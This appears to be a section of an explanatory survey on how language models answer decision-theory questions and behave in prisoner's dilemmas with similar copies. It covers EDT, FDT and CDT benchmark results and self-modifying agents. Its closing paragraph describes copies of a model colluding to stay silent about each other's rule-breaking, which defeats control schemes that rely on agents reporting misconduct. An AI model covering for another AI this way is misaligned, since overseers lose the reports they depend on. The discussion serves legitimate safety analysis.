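Models' verdicts have been moving towards EDT. Kundu and colleagues credit Oesterheld's team with first finding that more capable models favour EDT more, and cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 as showing the same pattern. Later figures from the benchmark's creators show a correlation between skill and disagreement with CDT of about 0.8 across all the models tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody knows why, but suggested causes include training on several agents at once and training on text from LessWrong, a forum where many people reject CDT. Anthropic's *System Card*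 (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a decision theory evaluation alongside tests for honesty and reckless behaviour.

An answer that agrees with EDT doesn't show that a model follows EDT, because FDT gives the same answer to most of the questions. When the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, each named FDT in all 100 samples.

Disagreement with EDT can be equally hard to interpret. Cooper, who checked the benchmark's questions, reviewed those where Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with EDT. On 13 of them, she thought EDT, its updateless version and FDT all agreed, so none of the three theories explains the model's answer. One of these was a disguised version of the smoking lesion problem. With the tickle defence, EDT recommends the equivalent of smoking, as FDT does, but the model abstained.

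She set aside another 16 answers because the questions also tested something else. One question was whether an AI assistant must warn its user that a program she has written will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal decision theorist than an evidential one. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The benchmark counts this answer as favouring CDT, but a model could also give it on the assumption that the user wouldn't care.

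Verdicts can also change with the wording of the question. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 recommended taking both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

### What language models do

Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices instead of their opinions. They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They collected 10 responses for each setting.

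When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six models always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and its reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate agent it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity (7 out of 10 responses) and never above that. GPT-4o both cooperated and defected at every level.

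The researchers also worked out when cooperation is stable. Let b be the probability that the other player would follow if you changed your choice. With the payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 from the copying example, two cooperators have no reason to switch to defection if:

2 ≥ (b × 1) + ((1 − b) × 3)

This holds when b is at least 1/2. If b is 0, the other player never follows and we get the usual result that both should defect. If b is 1, the players are exact copies and should cooperate.

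The models' written reasoning is fairly consistent with this account. An automated judge found that the models nearly always aimed at their own payoff and hardly ever at the players' joint welfare. Arguments that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96 per cent of the reasoning.

Other results fit EDT less well. Three models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20, cooperated in some responses when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were only random noise, though EDT gives a model no reason to cooperate because of a score it knows is noise. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of difference. So part of the cooperation may be a response to the word "similarity" rather than to evidence about what the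 other player will do.

Even these choices were made in short games with stated payoffs, so they may not predict what a model does in a long task where nobody points out that its counterpart is a copy. A more direct test of self-recommendation would be to ask a model to choose the instructions for an agent that will act on its behalf, later give the model the same problem to decide itself, and compare the two choices. Cooperation rates and counts of answers that agree with EDT don't measure whether those choices match.

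### What a designer can learn from the test

If an agent follows a consistent rule and can modify itself, the test helps predict whether it will keep that rule. Suppose an agent that follows CDT can rewrite itself at a cost of $100, and that a predictor may later scan it for a Newcomb problem. If the problem arises, the agent gains $979,000 by having become a one-boxer for it, so CDT recommends the rewrite if the agent's credence that the problem will arise is above about 0.0001. A designer who tested only the original agent would then not have tested the program that is running.

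Passing the test is a much weaker assurance. Son-of-CDT has no reason by its own standard to change, yet it still pays the retro blackmailer. An agent that follows Maximin may also have no reason by its own standard to change. *Functional Decision Theory* describes the theory as stable, as far as its proponents know, on problems they consider fair, but a designer can't implement it until someone works out how to compute its recommendations.

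The test also scores every strategy by the agent's utilities, which may differ from what the designer wants. MacDermott and colleagues note that some proposals for controlling AI systems have several agents police each other, in the hope that they will report misconduct. Suppose two copies of a model have both broken a rule, and their payoffs for staying silent or reporting are those of the prisoner's dilemma. They will both stay silent and get 2 each if they follow EDT or FDT, but will report each other and get 1 each if they follow CDT. Before the copying, all three theories would rank mutual silence above mutual reporting, but the designer needs the reports.
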